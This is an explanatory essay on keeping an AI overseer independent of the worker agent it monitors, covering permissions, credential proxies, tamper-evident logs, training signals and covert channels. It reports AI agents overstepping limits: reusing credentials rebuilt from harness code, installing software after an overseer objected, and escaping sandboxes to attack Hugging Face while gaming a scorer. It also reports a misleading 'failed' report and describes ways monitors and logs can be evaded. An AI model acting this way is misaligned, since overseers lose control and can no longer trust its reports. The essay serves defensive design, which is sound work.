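Least privilege is hard to apply to agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents are valuable because they work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a user who connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token that isn't limited to specific repositories. The agent can then use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can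 access. If that user also maintains the overseer, the agent can write to the overseer's code.

The problem seems to be common. Tenable reports that 18% of organisations have AI services with administrative permissions that they rarely audit. Tenable sells cloud-security products, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but even a much lower share would be worrying because an administrator can access everything.

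*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends limiting which tools an agent can see, letting it use a tool only when the current step requires it, and restricting the arguments it can pass, the amount of data it gets back, and what it can delegate to other agents. The limits on arguments matter most here because the worker may need a tool that edits settings, but it never needs to change the overseer's settings.

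Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege is that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, as long as different people hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. They compared this to a bank's safe-deposit boxes. But the protection is lost if a single identity can reach both keys. For example, an administrator who can reset both approvers' passwords can approve anything alone.

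A related principle, separation of duties, is that one person should not hold certain powers together. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards agency, covers this in control AC-5, which recommends, among other things, that the people who administer access control do not also administer audit. The administrator in the example does both, and could give the worker a new permission and then delete the record of its use. The company should split the role between two administrators, one for the worker's permissions and one for the overseer and its records. Neither should be able to change the other's permissions.

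### The confused deputy

The pipeline in the hidden path is a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from a "nearly true" story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about a company that rented out time on its computers.

The company had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it to receive the debugging output. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the bills.

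The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. The company added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. By Hardy's last count, the rules for opening a file contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and give permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply. The same approach would fix the pipeline. The worker would supply a capability that covered only the company's product, and the pipeline would use it to install the worker's change, so any edit to the overseer's settings would fail.

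Capabilities are difficult to add to an existing system, and Hardy thought that some attempts to combine them with older mechanisms had got the worst of both. A simpler measure is to attach the requester's identity to each request. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent working for a particular person use its own identity and carry that person's as well. It can then do only what both may do:

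> permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions

This becomes harder when agents delegate to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission making a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent accepting the request as legitimate. Language models are particularly prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on identity and delegation. One showed formally that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

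An overseer could also become a confused deputy, because it reads text that the worker wrote and has permissions that the worker lacks. This is a good reason to give the overseer very few permissions.

### The agent that got its own credential

The Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services. Microsoft has deployed more than 1,300 of them on its own services and credits them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents. In the first design, code written by the model ran on the same machine as the agent's harness, the software that runs the model, enforces policy and fetches credentials.

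Microsoft describes an early test in which the agent had to propose a code change on GitHub. Its short-lived token expired, and the harness should have supplied a new one. But the agent could read the harness's source code and used it to reconstruct the login procedure. It asked a researcher to complete the login, then saved the resulting credentials, including one for obtaining more tokens, so it could use them again.

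Nobody had attacked or misled the agent, and it was apparently only trying to get a working token so that it could finish the task. It needed to read the harness but not change it, so a graph of write permissions would have missed the path. The path also included a person, since the agent couldn't complete the login without the researcher. Microsoft concluded that better checks on the same machine would not have solved the problem, because the agent could have inspected, changed or stopped them.

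The redesign separates the two. The model's reasoning and the harness stay in a trusted environment. The tools and the code that the model writes run in a small virtual machine, which connects to the harness through a narrow interface. The agent can act freely inside this machine, but can't reach the software that sets its policy or fetches its credentials. The machine can contact outside services only if a rule permits it. In another incident, the agent sent a test screenshot to a free online text-recognition service because it had no tool for reading images. It could still try this, but the request would be blocked.

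The tools still had to log in to GitHub and other services. If Microsoft had put the credentials in the virtual machine, any code running there could have copied them. It used a credential proxy instead, a program that holds or obtains the real keys and adds them to requests as they leave. When the agent pushes code to GitHub:

1. The tool asks for a credential in the usual way and gets a handle, a string that has no value anywhere else.
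2. The tool sends its request, with the handle, to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that the destination and operation are the approved ones, and that nobody has used the handle before.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and sends the request on.

A handle for one repository doesn't work for another, and a copied handle stops working once the request is complete. Microsoft did not have to rewrite any of the tools.

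Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about where the real credentials go. It says that tool code never handles tokens directly, but also that a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. Tokens for the agent's own cloud identity last about an hour. If real tokens reach the process, code running there might copy them, and the documentation's claim that theft is "structurally impossible" would be too strong.

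### What the proxy leaves open

A proxy can't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. In a third incident, Microsoft told the agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut a machine down anyway because it remembered a similar case in which doing so had been safe. Microsoft now requires a person to approve every change the agent makes, and blocks all deletions. It is building a separate guard to approve low-risk changes automatically, but calls this the least settled part of the design.

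Secrets can also reach the agent as ordinary data. The agent once found a customer's credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. The proxy protects the credentials the agent uses to log in, but not those it finds in files. Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it.

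Microsoft also admits to two gaps that it has since closed. An action blocked in one tool was still possible by another route, and an external tool server could quietly expand what it did after Microsoft had approved it. Callahan, on the news site Forkast, describes a flaw that outsiders found in the Azure SRE Agent. A missing authorisation check let attackers get past the agent's security boundary, and the flaw was scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft's account gives no figures on how well the redesign has resisted attack, so the redesign is best treated as careful but unproven.

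There are other ways to build a proxy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian that holds the credentials, checks that the agent has permission and carries out the operation itself. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, proposes credentials that work only with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives, so a thief who copied only the credential couldn't use it. But in the standard that Silverlock cites, the proof made with the second key covers a request's address and method, not its contents. The harness therefore has to finalize the whole request before checking it and then send exactly that version.

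All these designs concentrate power in the proxy. Thakker warns that a proxy adding credentials to any request an agent makes is itself a confused deputy, and that storing secrets in a vault on the agent's own machine only moves them. The authority graph should include the proxy, with an arrow to every identity whose keys it holds. If the worker and the overseer use the same proxy, anyone who can change its rules may be able to act as the overseer.

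### The monitor's own keys

The overseer needs permission to read the records but should not be able to change or delete them. NIST recommends read-only access to audit records even for some privileged users, because someone who can delete records can cover up malicious activity. An overseer with read-only access can't destroy evidence even if text in the records misleads it.

A separate identity provider would protect the overseer against impersonation. An identity provider checks logins and issues tokens, and whoever controls it can usually issue a token in anyone's name. If the worker and the overseer share one, their separate keys depend on the same administrators. A separate cloud account also helps, because a role with full power over the worker's account normally has none in another. The company then has to examine only the few permissions that cross between accounts, instead of every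 role in a shared account. This separation requires a second set of administrators and a lot of duplicated setup, which may be too much for a small company.

A valid token doesn't prove that the right program is using it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential, and that one agent can pass itself off as another unless the credential is tied to a particular running copy. The gate that waits for the overseer's verdict needs credentials tied in this way, or it might accept a verdict from a copy of the overseer that the worker started. The keys that sign the overseer's logs need the same protection.

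The overseer should pause workers with a separate credential that can't do anything else. An attacker who steals it can stop the company's work but can't read the records, approve a tool call or restart a paused worker. A person should have to authorise each restart.

The pause must also take effect while the worker is running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns against checking permissions only at the start of a task, and against stopping a supervising agent while its helpers carry on. Suppose the company revokes the worker's permissions just after the worker receives a token that lasts an hour. If the services that accept the token don't check whether it is still valid, a worker that runs one command every two seconds could run 1,800 more commands before the token expires. A credential proxy can prevent this by refusing to exchange any more handles on behalf of the worker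 and its helpers.

Two people should have to approve any change to the overseer's prompt, model, settings or permissions. At least one should come from outside the team that depends on the worker, because that team has a reason to want fewer alarms. Neither approver should be an AI agent that the overseer monitors. Pausing the worker should not need two people, because the delay could be harmful. NIST makes a similar exception to two-person approval when safety requires an immediate response.

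### Is the monitor a prize for attackers?

One objection to this arrangement is that an overseer with access to every agent's records is an excellent target, because an attacker would otherwise have to break into many systems to collect the same information. A flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent exposed much the same material that an overseer reads. According to SecurityV0 (2026), the flaw, which Microsoft disclosed in April, let anyone with a free account watch another customer's live session. The stream included the users' prompts, the agent's reasoning, and every command with its output. In the researcher's test, it also included deployment credentials for live web applications. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

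Read-only access is a weaker defence if the records contain working credentials, because anyone who steals that access can use the credentials too. The authority graph therefore needs an arrow from the overseer to every identity whose key appears in the records. To prevent this, the gateway should remove secrets before it stores anything. Removing them barely limits the overseer, which can notice that the worker printed a password without knowing what the password is.

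Silverlock goes further and argues that useful logs don't require whole prompts, reasoning or responses. That may be right for a conventional audit, but an AI overseer often needs the context to judge whether an action was reasonable. OpenAI's reviewer model, for example, reads the agent's reasoning as well as its tool use. A company that removes too much of this context will leave little for an attacker to steal, but its overseer won't be much use.

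A better defence is to make the information hard to send out. Thakker tests any agent by checking whether it combines private data, text from people outside the company's control and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data after reading one malicious email. An overseer can hardly avoid the first two, so it shouldn't have the third. It needs no general internet access, and its alerts can go to a fixed list of people.

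The company can also divide the records. With 200 workers and ten overseers, each overseer could hold a key to the records of 20 workers, and a thief who stole one key would get a tenth of the records. But no overseer could then detect a problem spread across workers in different groups. If an alert suggests such a problem, a person could give an overseer a second key, valid for one hour, to the other groups' records.

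## Does the monitor see what happened, or what the monitored system reports?

An overseer with its own hardware and keys can still reach the wrong verdict if it relies on records the worker wrote. Suppose the worker deletes a customer's files and reports that it "tidied up temporary storage". If the overseer reads only the report, it will approve the deletion, even though nobody has tampered with its program or prompt.

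Data separation prevents this by keeping the overseer's data where the worker can't change it. The overseer has four data stores, and each needs different permissions. The evidence store holds records of what the worker did. The rule store holds the overseer's prompt, its thresholds and the list of actions that need approval. The memory store holds the overseer's notes from earlier sessions, and the findings store holds its verdicts and alerts.

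| Store | Who may write | Who may read | If the worker could write | If the worker could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The gateway and the systems that receive the worker's calls; they may add records but not change them | Overseer, investigators | It could delete or invent records | It could learn which actions leave no record |
| Rules | Two people acting together | Overseer, auditors | It could permit itself anything | It could stay just below each threshold |
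| Memory | Overseer | Overseer, the people who maintain it | It could plant a false precedent | It could learn what the overseer suspects |
| Findings | Overseer, which may add but not delete; people, who may close an alert and give a reason | Engineers, investigators | It could close an alert about itself | It could learn which actions get past the overseer |

The worker needs to know which actions are forbidden so it can avoid them, but the company doesn't have to show it the thresholds at which the overseer raises an alarm.

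The overseer shouldn't be able to write its own rules either. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a conceptual, so far untested design in which a monitor that issues findings may not change its detection policy in response to what it observes. The evidence includes text from the worker, and if that text persuaded the overseer to add an exception, the exception would apply to every later case. Each finding also records the version of the rules that applied at the time, so nobody can excuse an old action by changing the rules afterwards.

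Memory is probably the hardest store to protect, because the overseer bases what it writes there on what the worker does. If the worker deploys new code every Friday for two months, the overseer may note that Friday deployments are routine and check the next one less carefully. A remembered precedent can even replace a check. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent relied on one when it shut down a machine without finishing its safety checks. The company can require each note to cite the records behind it, make notes expire, and give the rules priority over memory. If it keeps those records, it can also erase the memory and rebuild it.

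Findings should go into a log that the overseer can't edit. Brömme points out that a compromised monitor can issue a well-formed but false finding. A separate log at least lets investigators see what the overseer concluded at the time and which records it used.

### Three accounts of one action

When the worker calls a tool, the overseer may have three accounts of what happened: the worker's summary, the gateway's record of the call, and a receipt from the system that received the call. The receipt is usually the best evidence because the worker normally has no control over it, and the summary is usually the worst because the worker writes all of it.

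The order can change with the question. The gateway's record shows that the worker sent a command to delete a folder, but not that the folder is gone. Only the summary explains why the worker wanted to delete it, so the overseer should still read the summary, but as a claim to check. A receipt is no more reliable than a summary if the worker controls the system that issued it. The worker in the example can start servers, so it could call one of its own servers and have it return any receipt. NIST lists digital signatures and message receipts among the ways to prove who sent or received a message. If the storage service signs its receipts with a key that the worker can't reach, the worker can't forge one.

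Agents can also mistake their own files for evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recounts a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. An overseer that found the file could have made the same mistake, unless the record showed who had created the file and what sources they had used.

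### An installation that had "failed"

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent's summary did not match the state of the computer. A university laboratory in Cincinnati used six agents. The primary agent handled daily operations and had unrestricted command-line access. The oversight agent, which ran on another company's model, read raw data instead of the primary agent's summaries. The times below count from when the head of the laboratory forwarded for discussion a social-media thread about a software tool.

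| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 hours before | The primary agent recommended installing the tool. The oversight agent objected, the head of the laboratory agreed to wait, and the oversight agent told the primary agent to stand down. |
| 2–3 minutes | The head of the laboratory wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking". The primary agent treated this as approval and began installing. |
| 4 minutes | It installed 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed the laboratory's own 17. |
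| 7 minutes | It installed a program for the whole machine. |
| 10 minutes | It tried to install another program with administrator rights, and the machine refused. |
| 12 minutes | The head of the laboratory noticed and told it to stop. |
| 18 hours | It reported to the oversight agent that the installation had failed because a component was missing. The oversight agent listed the machine-wide programs, found the new one and removed it. |
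| 3 days | A forensic review found the 107 components and the damaged registry. |

An overseer that trusted the report would have concluded that the machine was unchanged. The report was accurate about the last step but left out everything that had worked. Under structured questioning, the primary agent later gave a different account, describing a breach of its instructions. Cuadros and Maiga treat the second account as a generated story too, and rely on the logs where they can.

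The overseer had access to raw data, but it checked the machine-wide programs and not the folders or the registry, even though the shell log contained the command that filled the folders. The primary agent had been able to install the program that the overseer found, so it could presumably have uninstalled it before the review, and the list of programs would then have looked normal. A record of the install and uninstall commands, stored out of the agent's reach, would have exposed this.

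One case can show that an agent's report can be badly wrong and that an overseer with raw data can correct part of it, but not how often either happens. The case is also weak evidence that the overseer would have caught the problem alone, because the head of the laboratory had stopped the agent 18 hours earlier and the overseer ran only when that same person opened a session. The overseer also used a different model from the agent and hadn't seen the thread, so nobody can tell how much the raw data contributed. One of the two researchers built the system and took part in the incident.

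### When two sources are really one

When two records agree, the overseer can be more confident only if the same fault or person couldn't have produced both. Brömme argues that distinct sources are not necessarily independent. To judge whether they are, the overseer also has to know who controls each source, how it is authenticated, what protects its records from alteration, and which failures the two share.

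If a dashboard takes its numbers from the gateway's log, the overseer can't use it to check the log. The cloud provider's own record of the worker's calls would be a better second source, but if one administrator can edit both the record and the log, they offer no protection against that administrator. Having a second language model confirm the worker's transcript adds very little, because all of its information about the event comes from the worker.

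Brömme gives an example of sources in conflict. An agent reports that a privileged tool call failed, while the gateway's record shows that the call went out successfully and the outside system's record shows that it arrived. In the company with the worker agent, this might be a call to delete a folder. The overseer would deal with it as follows:

1. It looks up which sources the rules require for such a call. Here they require the gateway's record and the storage service's receipt.
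2. It checks that both sources were working at the time and that both records refer to the same call.
3. It marks the call as observed.
4. It keeps the worker's report and opens a separate finding that the sources conflict.

If the rules didn't specify which sources to prefer, the overseer would have to mark the call as unknown. It couldn't take a majority vote, because two of the three sources might share a fault.

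The two records could conflict even if the worker was honest. The storage service's reply may have been lost, and the worker may have taken the silence for a failure. This mistake would still matter, because a worker that believes a payment failed may send it again. The records also don't show whether the service finished deleting the folder, so the overseer would have to check the folder.

### When a record is missing

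An overseer also has to interpret missing records. Suppose the rules require a person to approve every deployment, and the overseer finds no approval for one that happened at 2:10 p.m. The missing approval is suspicious if the approval system was recording normally, but if the system was down from 2:00 to 2:20, the overseer can't tell whether anyone approved the deployment.

Brömme separates the two situations by asking whether a matching record exists and, as a different question, whether the overseer would have been able to see one. A required event can then be in one of four states:

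- Observed: a valid matching record exists.
- Unobserved: no matching record exists, and every required source was working.
- Violated: reliable records show something that the rules forbid, such as a deployment that ran before its approval.
- Unknown: a source was down, or the overseer can't settle who acted, when, or which record to believe.

Even "unobserved" doesn't prove that the event never happened. Someone may have approved the deployment by telephone.

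Brömme also defines a ratio for the events that should have happened by a given time:

> match ratio = observed events ÷ all events now due

If 20 events are due and the overseer has observed 17, failed to observe one and can't judge two, the ratio is 17/20, or 85%. Leaving out the two unknown events would raise it to 17/18, or about 94%, and would let the worker improve its score by breaking the recorder. Counting unknown events in the total removes that incentive, although the ratio still doesn't account for harmful actions that the rules don't cover.

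When the state is unknown, the company can respond as it would to a missing overseer. It can stop the worker before actions that are hard to undo, and otherwise allow a short grace period while someone restores the source.

### How a log can reveal tampering

All of this depends on nobody altering the records after the gateway writes them. The simplest protection is to send each record to a separate, trusted machine as soon as it is written. But if the connection fails and the gateway holds the records, an intruder can change them until they are sent.

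Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a log for a machine that an attacker might take over. An earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the method in full. It begins with a hash chain, which applies a hash to each entry together with the result for the entry before:

> chain value 300 = hash(chain value 299, entry 300)

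Changing entry 300 changes chain value 300 and every value after it. But a chain alone offers little protection, because calculating a hash requires no secret. An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can change entry 300 and recalculate every chain value from 300 on.

Schneier and Kelsey therefore added a secret key that changes with every entry. The gateway and the trusted machine both start with key 1. For each entry, the gateway does the following:

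1. It calculates the chain value.
2. It uses the current key to calculate a tag for the chain value. Only someone with the key can produce the right tag.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one.
4. It erases the current key.

> tag 300 = MAC(key 300, chain value 300)
>
> key 301 = hash(key 300)

A MAC, or message authentication code, is the standard way to calculate such a tag. Nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards, so key 301 doesn't reveal key 300. The trusted machine still has key 1 and can compute all the later keys from it.

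Suppose an intruder takes over the gateway just after it writes entry 500 and erases key 500. The intruder finds key 501 and can write anything from entry 501 onwards, with valid tags. No logging method can prevent that without help from outside the machine. But the intruder can't produce new tags for entries 1 to 500, so if they change entry 300, the tags from 300 to 500 no longer match. They can't read those entries either, because the gateway encrypted each one with a key derived from that entry's erased key. If they take over before the gateway erases key 500, they can also falsify entry 500.

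The person checking the log has to check every tag, because a valid tag on the latest chain value doesn't prove that the earlier entries are unaltered. Schneier and Kelsey thought it did, but Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* showed otherwise. The intruder can change entry 300, recalculate the chain up to 500, and then add entry 501 with a valid tag, so someone who checks only tag 501 will find nothing wrong.

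### Cutting off the end

The intruder may instead delete entries 481 to 500, which are most likely to show the break-in. The remaining 480 entries still have a correct chain and correct tags. The intruder can't add new entries after these without key 481, but they can leave the log as it is. The log then looks complete to the trusted machine, as if the gateway had had nothing to record since entry 480.

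Schneier and Kelsey's design includes a closing entry, so a finished log without one is suspicious, but this doesn't help while the log is still open. The gateway could also write an entry every ten seconds, even when nothing has happened, so that the trusted machine can check for roughly the expected number. Ma and Tsudik object that a fixed rate suits most logging systems badly because events come in bursts, but a gateway can add regular entries to its ordinary ones. This seems to be little extra work for a gateway that already sends heartbeats.

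Ma and Tsudik's own solution combines all the tags into one. After each entry, the gateway folds the new tag into a running total and erases the separate tag. At entry 500, the intruder finds a total that covers all 500 entries and can't work out what the total was at entry 480. If they delete the last 20 entries, the total no longer matches the log. This works only if no old total survives, for example in a backup, because the intruder could restore it along with the shorter log it matches. In the basic version, checking a single entry requires checking the whole log.

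### Proving one entry among a million

A hash chain is slow to check when an overseer or outside auditor needs only a few entries. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead and assumed that the machine keeping the log might be untrustworthy from the start.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates such a tree with four records. The hashes of the records are A, B, D and F. A and B together give the hash C, D and F give G, and C and G give a single hash at the top, H. If any record changes, H changes as well. An auditor who holds H and wants to check record 3 needs the record and only two other hashes, F and C. The auditor hashes the record to get D, combines D with F to get G, combines C with G, and compares the result with H.

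Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels has room for about a million records, so about 20 hashes can prove that one of them is in the log. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a log of 80 million events contained a given event, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. On one processor core, the prototype added 1,750 events a second, while a company with 200 workers that each run a command every two seconds would produce 100 a second.

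The logging machine could still keep two trees and show one to the overseer and the other to an auditor. Crosby and Wallach therefore require it to prove that each new top hash extends the previous one, and the people who receive top hashes have to compare them. The tree is useful only if someone audits it, because the machine can alter the records beneath any hash that it can predict nobody will check.

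Sharing top hashes also limits how much an intruder can delete from the end of the log undetected. If the gateway sends a top hash to an outside auditor every minute, the intruder can remove at most the last minute of records without contradicting a hash the auditor already holds.

### Storage that can't be rewritten

Cryptography can reveal that someone deleted a log, but it can't restore the log. To guard against that loss, Schneier and Kelsey suggested recording logs on write-once discs or paper. NIST's control on protecting audit information, AU-9, lists write-once media as an optional enhancement. Under AU-9, recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs qualify, but tapes and USB drives with a write-protection switch don't, because someone can flip the switch. A cloud retention setting that an administrator can turn off is closer to a write-protection switch than to write-once media.

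Other parts of AU-9 recommend storing records on a physically separate system, preferably with a different operating system, so that one flaw is less likely to expose both the worker's machine and the evidence. Two people may have to approve moving or deleting records. The control also requires an alert when the company detects unauthorised access or changes, and an overseer needs to know if its evidence has changed.

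Write-once hardware has its own weakness. Crosby and Wallach point out that a commercial "write only" appliance is secure only if it works correctly, whereas a cryptographic log can prove that it has worked correctly. It seems sensible to use both, since the hardware preserves the records and the proofs show whether anyone tampered with them. However, if the gateway records only the worker's summary, the company can verify that the summary is unaltered but not that it is accurate.

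### Keeping the scores out of training

The worker can also learn about the overseer's findings through training, without opening the findings store. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends excluding safety monitors' scores from any reward or training signal applied to the agents, because including them would reward agents for evading oversight.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 10,000 training tasks, and the monitor flags 90 of them. If the company penalises the model for those 90, the model may learn not to take shortcuts, or it may learn to take only the kind that the monitor misses, since those ten still earn the full reward. Alarms would become rare in both cases, so the company could no longer use the monitor to tell which lesson the model had learned.

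A company that discovers bad behaviour naturally wants to train it away, but this rule prevents it from using the most obvious material, the overseer's findings. It could instead fix the tasks that rewarded the shortcut, or train with a different grader and keep the overseer as an independent check. Using a different grader helps less if the grader and the overseer miss the same things.

Engineers can also easily break the rule by accident. If they remove every transcript that the overseer flagged before training the next model, its scores still shape the training data. The findings store therefore needs a list of permitted readers that excludes the training pipeline, and the same two people who approve changes to the rules should have to approve any exceptions.

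### How much to keep

Full records are useful because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. In the Cincinnati laboratory, the first installation command stopped at a confirmation prompt. The same command with "--yes" added then installed 107 components. A log that kept only the names of commands would have shown two identical entries. NIST recommends using a separate system to analyse the full text of privileged commands, including their parameters.

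Storing all this is fairly cheap. If each of 200 workers runs a command every two seconds around the clock, and each record takes 5 kilobytes, the company collects about 43 gigabytes a day, or 16 terabytes a year. Ma and Tsudik estimate that Schneier and Kelsey's chain values and tags add at least 64 bytes to each record, which is just over 1% of 5 kilobytes. Having a language model read the records costs far more than storing them.

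Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. The records may contain customers' files, employees' messages and medical or financial details, and the people concerned may not know that an overseer reads them. Brömme recommends balancing what a monitor can see against data minimisation, limits on access and limits on retention. There are ways to do this without blinding the overseer:

- The company can restrict readers by type of record. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the encryption key for an entry depends partly on its type, so the trusted machine can give an auditor the keys to deployment records but not to payroll records.
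- It can put only the hash of a sensitive file in the permanent log and keep the file elsewhere for a limited time. Deleting the file later doesn't break the log, and until then the hash shows whether anyone has changed it.
- It can delete old records selectively. Crosby and Wallach's tree can carry a mark for important events, and the logging machine can then prove that it deleted only unmarked ones.

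Write-once storage makes deletion harder, since nobody can erase one customer's records from a disc. The company can instead encrypt each customer's records with a different key and destroy that key when it has to delete the records. Schneier and Kelsey's keys don't work for this, because the trusted machine can recalculate all of them from the first key.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records for a few months, then only the tool calls, the hashes and anything connected with an open finding. The period for full records should be much longer than the company usually takes to discover a problem. The laboratory needed three days to find damage it already had reason to look for, and a company with 200 workers may not know for weeks that anything is wrong.

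## What may pass between the monitor and the monitored system?

Even if the worker and its overseer have separate machines, keys and records, some information has to pass between them, and communication separation is meant to limit it to what the design allows. In the company with the worker agent, information could travel by any of these routes:

| Channel | Direction | What it should carry | What else it could carry |
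|---|---|---|---|
| Observation path | Worker to overseer | Tool calls, results, receipts | Text that the overseer takes as an instruction |
| Command path | Overseer to worker | Permission, refusal, pause | Clues about what sets off an alarm |
| Alerts | Overseer to engineer | A finding and the records behind it | The overseer's suspicions, if the worker can read the alert |
| Shared services (file stores, queues, ticket systems, agent memory) | Both | Files, jobs, requests, notes | Messages between workers; files that change how the overseer runs |
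| Covert channels | Both | Nothing | Anything, usually slowly |

The observation path, the command path and the alerts are in the company's design, so somebody has presumably thought about them. Shared services are easier to overlook because both agents have good reasons to use them, and covert channels don't appear in any design. People can also pass information between the agents. If the engineer tells the worker that reading the payroll table triggered the pause, the worker learns much more than it would from the pause alone.

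### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use somebody else's program without it leaking her data. A tax program, for example, has to read her accounts and might pass them to its owner, even if she stops it from opening her other files. Confining the program means preventing it from sending information to anyone except the customer. She would probably notice a wrong answer, but she usually couldn't tell that the program had leaked her data.

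Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory. Others are much less obvious. The program could encode a little data in the bill, which the program's owner has to see. It could open and close a file in a pattern that the owner's program reads by checking when the file is locked. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program could recover the data from changes in the machine's speed.

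A storage channel works by changing something that another program can look up, such as a file, a lock or the amount of free disk space. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* defines a timing channel as one that transmits information by when something happens rather than by what happens. Lampson used "covert channel" only for routes that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine, but the term now usually covers both storage and timing channels.

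An overseer can create a timing channel by accident. Suppose it approves routine calls in two seconds but takes 20 seconds over suspicious ones. The worker can tell from the wait that a call looked suspicious, even if the overseer then approves it. Fixing bugs won't remove the channel, because the overseer ought to spend longer on suspicious calls. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels in general as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

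The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it from calling any other program, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. He proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which a confined program may call another program, but that program must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. For AI agents, the rule applies to every shared service. A file store that 200 workers can read and write connects all 200 of them, however well each one is sandboxed.

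### A message board in a software store

OpenAI's agents found a connection of this kind in 2026. OpenAI trained and tested them in separate containers, many of which were supposed to have no internet access. But the agents had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package store, and many of them used the same credential for it. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

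| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training couldn't find a file it needed and left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began to write their own. |
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. |
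| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy use made the store crash. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it without the shared credential. |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resumed. |
| 8 July | Agents started a new message board in the rebuilt store and reached the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. |
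| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert, and OpenAI began to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had been involved in the break-in. |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. The figures are approximate because the three researchers, who examined the incident at OpenAI's offices as an outside check, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

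The agents were mostly trying to pass their tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and according to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The message board was a storage channel. The agents who started the first one didn't have to exploit a flaw because they all had permission to write to the store. When OpenAI rebuilt the store, it removed the shared credential and blocked the flaws it had found, but the agents could still leave traces that other agents could see. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could write on the new board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. Lampson's rule would have required OpenAI to confine the store too, for example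 by giving each agent its own copy, which would have been expensive with thousands of agents running at once.

A shared store can also connect the workers to their overseer. During the same period, agents replaced a trusted software package in the store's cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the replacement. But if an overseer had installed software from that store, the agents might have been able to choose what the overseer ran.

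The failure on 27 June was different, because the monitoring tool worked. It raised an alert, and the responders found the message board two weeks before the break-in. They may have been less alarmed because a cybersecurity test is supposed to involve hacking. The incident response leaders didn't grasp the message board's significance even when the store crashed a week later. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

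The response was also slow on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

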